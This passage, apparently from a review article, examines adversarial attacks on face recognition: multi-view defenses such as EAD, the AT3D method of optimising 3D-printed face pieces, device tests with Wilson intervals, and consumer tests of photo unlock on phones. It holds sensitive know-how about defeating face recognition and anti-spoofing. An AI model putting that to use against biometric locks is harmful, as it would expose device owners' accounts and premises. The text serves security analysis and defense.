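| PatchZero, trained on attacks | 85.9% | 27.3% | 20.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
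| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

PatchZero helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it but hardly helps against one who does. EAD works much better in both cases and avoids the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training caused in RobFR. REIN-EAD improves on EAD mostly against dodging by an attacker who has planned for the defense. The two perform about equally against Face3DAdv, and a difference of one or two points amounts to only one or two pairs.

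Part of the benefit comes just from having several views, though this works much better against older patches such as GenAP's than against those from Yang's own attack, Face3DAdv. When Wu and colleagues moved the camera at random and combined the views in an ordinary model, GenAP's impersonation rate fell to about 8%, because its patches aren't built to survive changes of angle. Face3DAdv still succeeded about 77% of the time. Replacing the ordinary model with EAD's running summary, still with random movement, reduced that to 31%. Learning where to look reduced it to 11%, and training on noise patches reduced it to 7%.

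The attacks designed against EAD were approximations, because calculating the gradient through a whole sequence of views took too much memory. The team averaged over possible camera movements instead, and an attacker with more computing power might do better. Both papers tested the face recognition version only in simulation, using the same kind of rebuilt faces for training and testing. EAD may also need extra hardware, since the camera on a phone or an access gate can't move around the user. Without it, the user would have to turn their head, which would only roughly produce the views EAD had selected.

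## 3D-printed face pieces tested on phones and access control systems

Many phones and access control systems run anti-spoofing checks as well as face recognition, some with extra sensors. A flat patch that fools the recognition model can still fail these checks, so Yang and his colleagues turned to attacks that change the shape of the face as well as its colours.

### What depth and infrared cameras add

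Anti-spoofing software that uses an ordinary colour camera checks for the texture of paper, the fine grid of a screen, or a lack of natural movement such as blinking. Wearable patches can pass such checks. For example, images of people wearing Face3DAdv patches passed a commercial liveness service about 85% of the time.

A depth camera measures how far each part of the face is from the device. Some cameras project infrared dots and calculate distance from how the dots shift, while others time how long light takes to return. A photograph held up to the camera is nearly flat, whereas the tip of a real nose is a few centimetres closer than the cheeks. A patch worn on the face is harder to detect because the rest of the face has normal depth. But a flat printed patch can copy only the shading of someone else's nose, so the measured depth doesn't match the shape in the colour image.

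Near-infrared cameras light the face with wavelengths people can't see and record the reflected light. Ink and paper often reflect this light differently from skin, and phone screens give off almost none of it. A pattern computed for colour images may therefore look quite different in infrared, or disappear. Thermal cameras instead measure the heat that the face gives off.

*Review on face liveness detection* (Xie, Bian and Lai, 2022) concluded that the most accurate methods at the time combined data from several types of sensor. But none of these sensors proves that a face is alive. *UiAs* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good 3D mask has realistic depth, moves with the wearer and absorbs body heat.

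### Searching for a face shape

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* presented AT3D, a method that computes the 3D shape and colours of a piece covering part of the attacker's face, such as the eyes and nose. The team designed it to get past face recognition and anti-spoofing at once on commercial systems whose internals they couldn't see.

Computer graphics usually represents a surface as a mesh of points joined into small triangles. The obvious attack would follow the gradient to move and recolour each point separately. A mesh of 10,000 points has 60,000 adjustable values, three for position and three for colour at each point. With that many values to adjust, the search can exploit quirks of the substitute model and can produce a jagged surface that looks nothing like a face.

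AT3D searches the coefficients of a 3D morphable model instead. Such a model builds every face from an average one:

shape = *s̄* + α₁*s*₁ + α₂*s*₂ + …

colour = *c̄* + β₁*c*₁ + β₂*c*₂ + …

Here *s̄* and *c̄* are the average shape and colour, and each *s*ᵢ or *c*ᵢ is one of the main ways in which real faces differ from that average. The coefficients α and β set how much of each difference to add. With *f* for the substitute model, *R*(α, β) for a picture of the attacker wearing the piece, and *x*ₜ for the target's photograph, impersonation in simplified form means finding

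min over α and β of ‖*f*(*R*(α, β)) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖²

Changing one coefficient moves many points together in a way that real faces vary, so the surface stays smooth and face-like. The search also adjusts far fewer numbers, so it is less likely to overfit the substitute model, as with GenAP's latent space.

The team first compared the methods on image files from CelebA-HQ, using ArcFace as the substitute model and covering the eyes and nose. On one commercial recognition service, the best 2D attack succeeded 36.25% of the time, compared with 75% for searching over mesh points and 87% for AT3D. These tests used no depth camera, so the 3D pieces' advantage came from how they looked in an ordinary picture.

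### Services and complete devices

Yang had already taken part in public tests of wearable attacks. His Tsinghua University page lists a win with Zihao Xiao and Yinpeng Dong in the adversarial patch competition at GeekPwn in 2019. The 2021 adversarial glasses project completed every challenge and earned a place on the contest's annual "Geek List". The page doesn't give the number of attempts or the thresholds. The glasses challenges involved recognition services, so they don't show whether the attacks work on phones or door locks with their own cameras and anti-spoofing.

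The AT3D paper reports physical tests on 50 pairs of attacker and target. When the attacker wore the printed piece, the average similarity score between the two people rose from about 22 to 82, from 9 to 84 and from 24 to 75 on three commercial recognition services. These increases are large, but the averages don't show how many pairs would have passed a particular threshold. Four commercial anti-spoofing services accepted the wearer as a live person in 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 cases.

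The team then tested two phones and two access control systems. These tests are the most informative in Yang's work on faces because each device used its own camera and anti-spoofing, and its maker's threshold. Altered image files had fooled Microsoft's service in most attempts, but the researchers had set that threshold themselves, and the files did not pass through a camera.

| Device | Wrong person accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
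|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 of 50 | 46% | 33–60% |
| Second | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Third | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| Fourth | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a small sample. With ten attempts, that range is very wide. The third device accepted more than twice as many attackers as the fourth, yet a true rate of 50% would be compatible with both results. The intervals also assume that the pairs are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if some attackers or targets appear in several pairs.

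Even the lowest figure, 11%, is serious for a security system. It is more than a thousand times NIST's limit of one in 10,000, though that limit covers only chance matches between strangers.

On the first device, recognition matched the attacker to the target in 33 of 50 attempts. Anti-spoofing stopped ten of those, leaving 23 successful attacks. The other 17 failed attacks had not fooled recognition. Anti-spoofing therefore let through 70% of the attempts that had fooled recognition, while the four commercial anti-spoofing services let through 82% to 96% of all attempts. Multiplying the 33 recognition successes by the services' pass rates would have predicted between 27 and 32 acceptances. The gap is small enough that chance could explain part of it, but it is still a good reason to test whole devices instead of combining results for their parts.

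The AT3D paper does not name the makers or models of the four devices, or identify which are phones. This protects the devices' owners, since a named device would be an obvious target until its maker fixed it, but it also prevents others from repeating the test on the same products or checking whether an update has solved the problem. The paper does not report any contact with the makers. Its funders include programmes run by Alibaba and by the phone makers Huawei and OPPO, but this does not indicate whose devices the team tested.

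### Resemblance and optimisation

AT3D starts its search from the coefficients of the target's own face, so the piece already resembles the target before optimisation. The paper's tables report no results for this unoptimised shape on the same attackers, either in image files or as a printed piece. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from the initial resemblance and how much from the adversarial search.

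On a commercial recognition service, the team's attack succeeded 84.75% of the time when the search began from the target's face and 45.25% when it began from random noise. Optimisation can evidently achieve something without starting from a likeness, but doing so added almost 40 points, about as much as moving from the best 2D attack to a 3D mesh in the earlier comparison. These figures don't show how well a plain copy of the target's face would have done, since a success rate of either 20% or 80% would be consistent with them.

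For flat patches, Xiao and colleagues did include this control, a plain copy of the same region of the target's face. On Face++, GenAP patches computed on ArcFace had a success rate ten percentage points higher than the copy's with CelebA-HQ photographs, but only 3.5 points higher with the lower-quality LFW photographs (21.25% against 17.75%). When the team used FaceNet as the substitute model, optimisation made the patch worse than the plain copy, with a success rate of 12.5% against 24.25% on Face++ with CelebA-HQ photographs. Xiao and colleagues reasonably take GenAP's advantage in the other tests as evidence that it does more than reproduce the target's features, but copying alone accounts for a large part of the success on Face++.

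Later work on dodging gives another reason to include such controls. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* compared a computed forehead patch with two simple ones, a rectangle of random noise and a piece of an unrelated person's forehead. The unrelated person's forehead, which the paper calls a "formidable baseline", succeeded more than 64% of the time on FaceNet without any optimisation. This dodging result can't be carried over to AT3D's impersonations, but it shows that a piece of an ordinary face can be effective.

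Plain 3D copies can also fool complete devices. *3D-printed heads let hackers – and cops – unlock your phone* (Whittaker, 2018) describes how the Forbes reporter Thomas Brewster commissioned a printed model of his own head and used it to test face unlock on a range of phones. The best recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested realistic full-face masks on popular phones and tablets, using three models from each of four manufacturers and making 30 attempts per device. The masks copied the enrolled user's face without adversarial optimisation. The devices accepted them in 64% of attempts on average, with rates from 37% to 83% depending on the manufacturer.

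Those rates are broadly similar to AT3D's 30% to 70%. They don't settle the question, because a full mask covers the attacker's whole face, while an AT3D piece leaves part of it visible and may need the optimisation to make up for that. A decisive test would compare optimised and unoptimised partial pieces of the same size on the same people and devices.

The choice of defense depends on why the face pieces work. If they exploit a quirk of the recognition network, adversarial training might help. If they work because the wearer really looks like the target, the network is doing roughly what its developers trained it to do, and the device has to rely on anti-spoofing to detect that part of the face isn't skin.

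### Phones on sale in 2026

Many current phones can be unlocked with a printed photograph of the owner, which is much simpler to make than a 3D-printed face piece. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64%) this way. The share unlocked rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. These are shares of the models tested, not of phones in use, so the risk to the public could be higher or lower depending on how the most popular models perform.

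Dutch tests had similar results. Of the phones the Dutch Consumers' Association had tested since June 2023, 133 were still on sale in July 2026, and a photograph unlocked 92 of those, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). Some of the phones that failed were flagship models costing more than €1,000. Every Apple and Google device passed.

Most of the phones that fail use only an ordinary front camera. Apple's Face ID and the systems on some Honor "Pro" models map the face in depth, which makes them much harder to fool. Google's Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 onwards achieve strong security without extra sensors. Their 2D system uses machine learning, meets Class 3, Android's highest biometric security level, and is considered safe enough for payments. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* also lists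 Samsung's Galaxy S26 series among the newer phones that passed the Which? tests, after the whole S25 range had failed.

Manufacturers mostly told Which? that they offer basic face unlock for convenience. Fairphone said its version is Class 1, the lowest level, which Android blocks from financial apps. It also said it was reviewing its user warnings. Honor acknowledged that 2D systems can be vulnerable to photographs, videos and silicone masks, and recommended its 3D models for sensitive uses. Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern for better protection, and noted that its phones require one after a restart or more than four hours without use. OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before turning the feature on. Oppo and Nothing gave no comment for publication.

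These replies concern photographs and only partly address the problem. Blocking face unlock in a banking app protects the account, but Speight points out that someone who reaches the home screen can still read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords.

A phone that rejects photographs can still be fooled by a 3D attack. All the phones and tablets that Chen and colleagues tested rejected flat fakes, but devices from all four manufacturers accepted masks. Chen and colleagues don't say which sensors the devices had, so we can't tell from their results how much a depth camera helps. The consumer tests also don't cover access control systems, which may use different cameras and stricter settings than phones. AT3D's results for those systems come from two unnamed products and are more than three years old.

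An attack with a printed piece also takes far more effort than holding up a photograph. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that AT3D requires specialised printing and a precise fit to the face, which most people could not manage. Chen and colleagues report that their custom masks cost about $2,000 each. That would deter a casual thief, but not necessarily someone trying to get into a particular person's bank account or workplace.

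Newer physical attacks may not need a printed object. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports fooling recognition and anti-spoofing algorithms simultaneously, with a high success rate across five open-source recognition models. Those models are not finished products, so the results may not carry over to real devices. On the first device tested in AT3D, many attacks that produced a successful match still failed to unlock it.

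Chen and colleagues propose checking the material of the face as well as its appearance. Their system, UiAs, sends out radio and sound waves, which skin reflects differently from materials such as resin or silicone. But the reflections also depend on the shape of the face. In a preliminary test, simple classifiers told skin from mask with 93% to 98% accuracy on people they had trained on, but only 57% to 62% on new people, not far above guessing. UiAs compares the two kinds of signal and subtracts what they have in common, mostly the shape, which raised accuracy on new people to 93.25%. About one decision in 15 would still be wrong, which is too many for a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day. Most devices would also need extra sensors to use UiAs.
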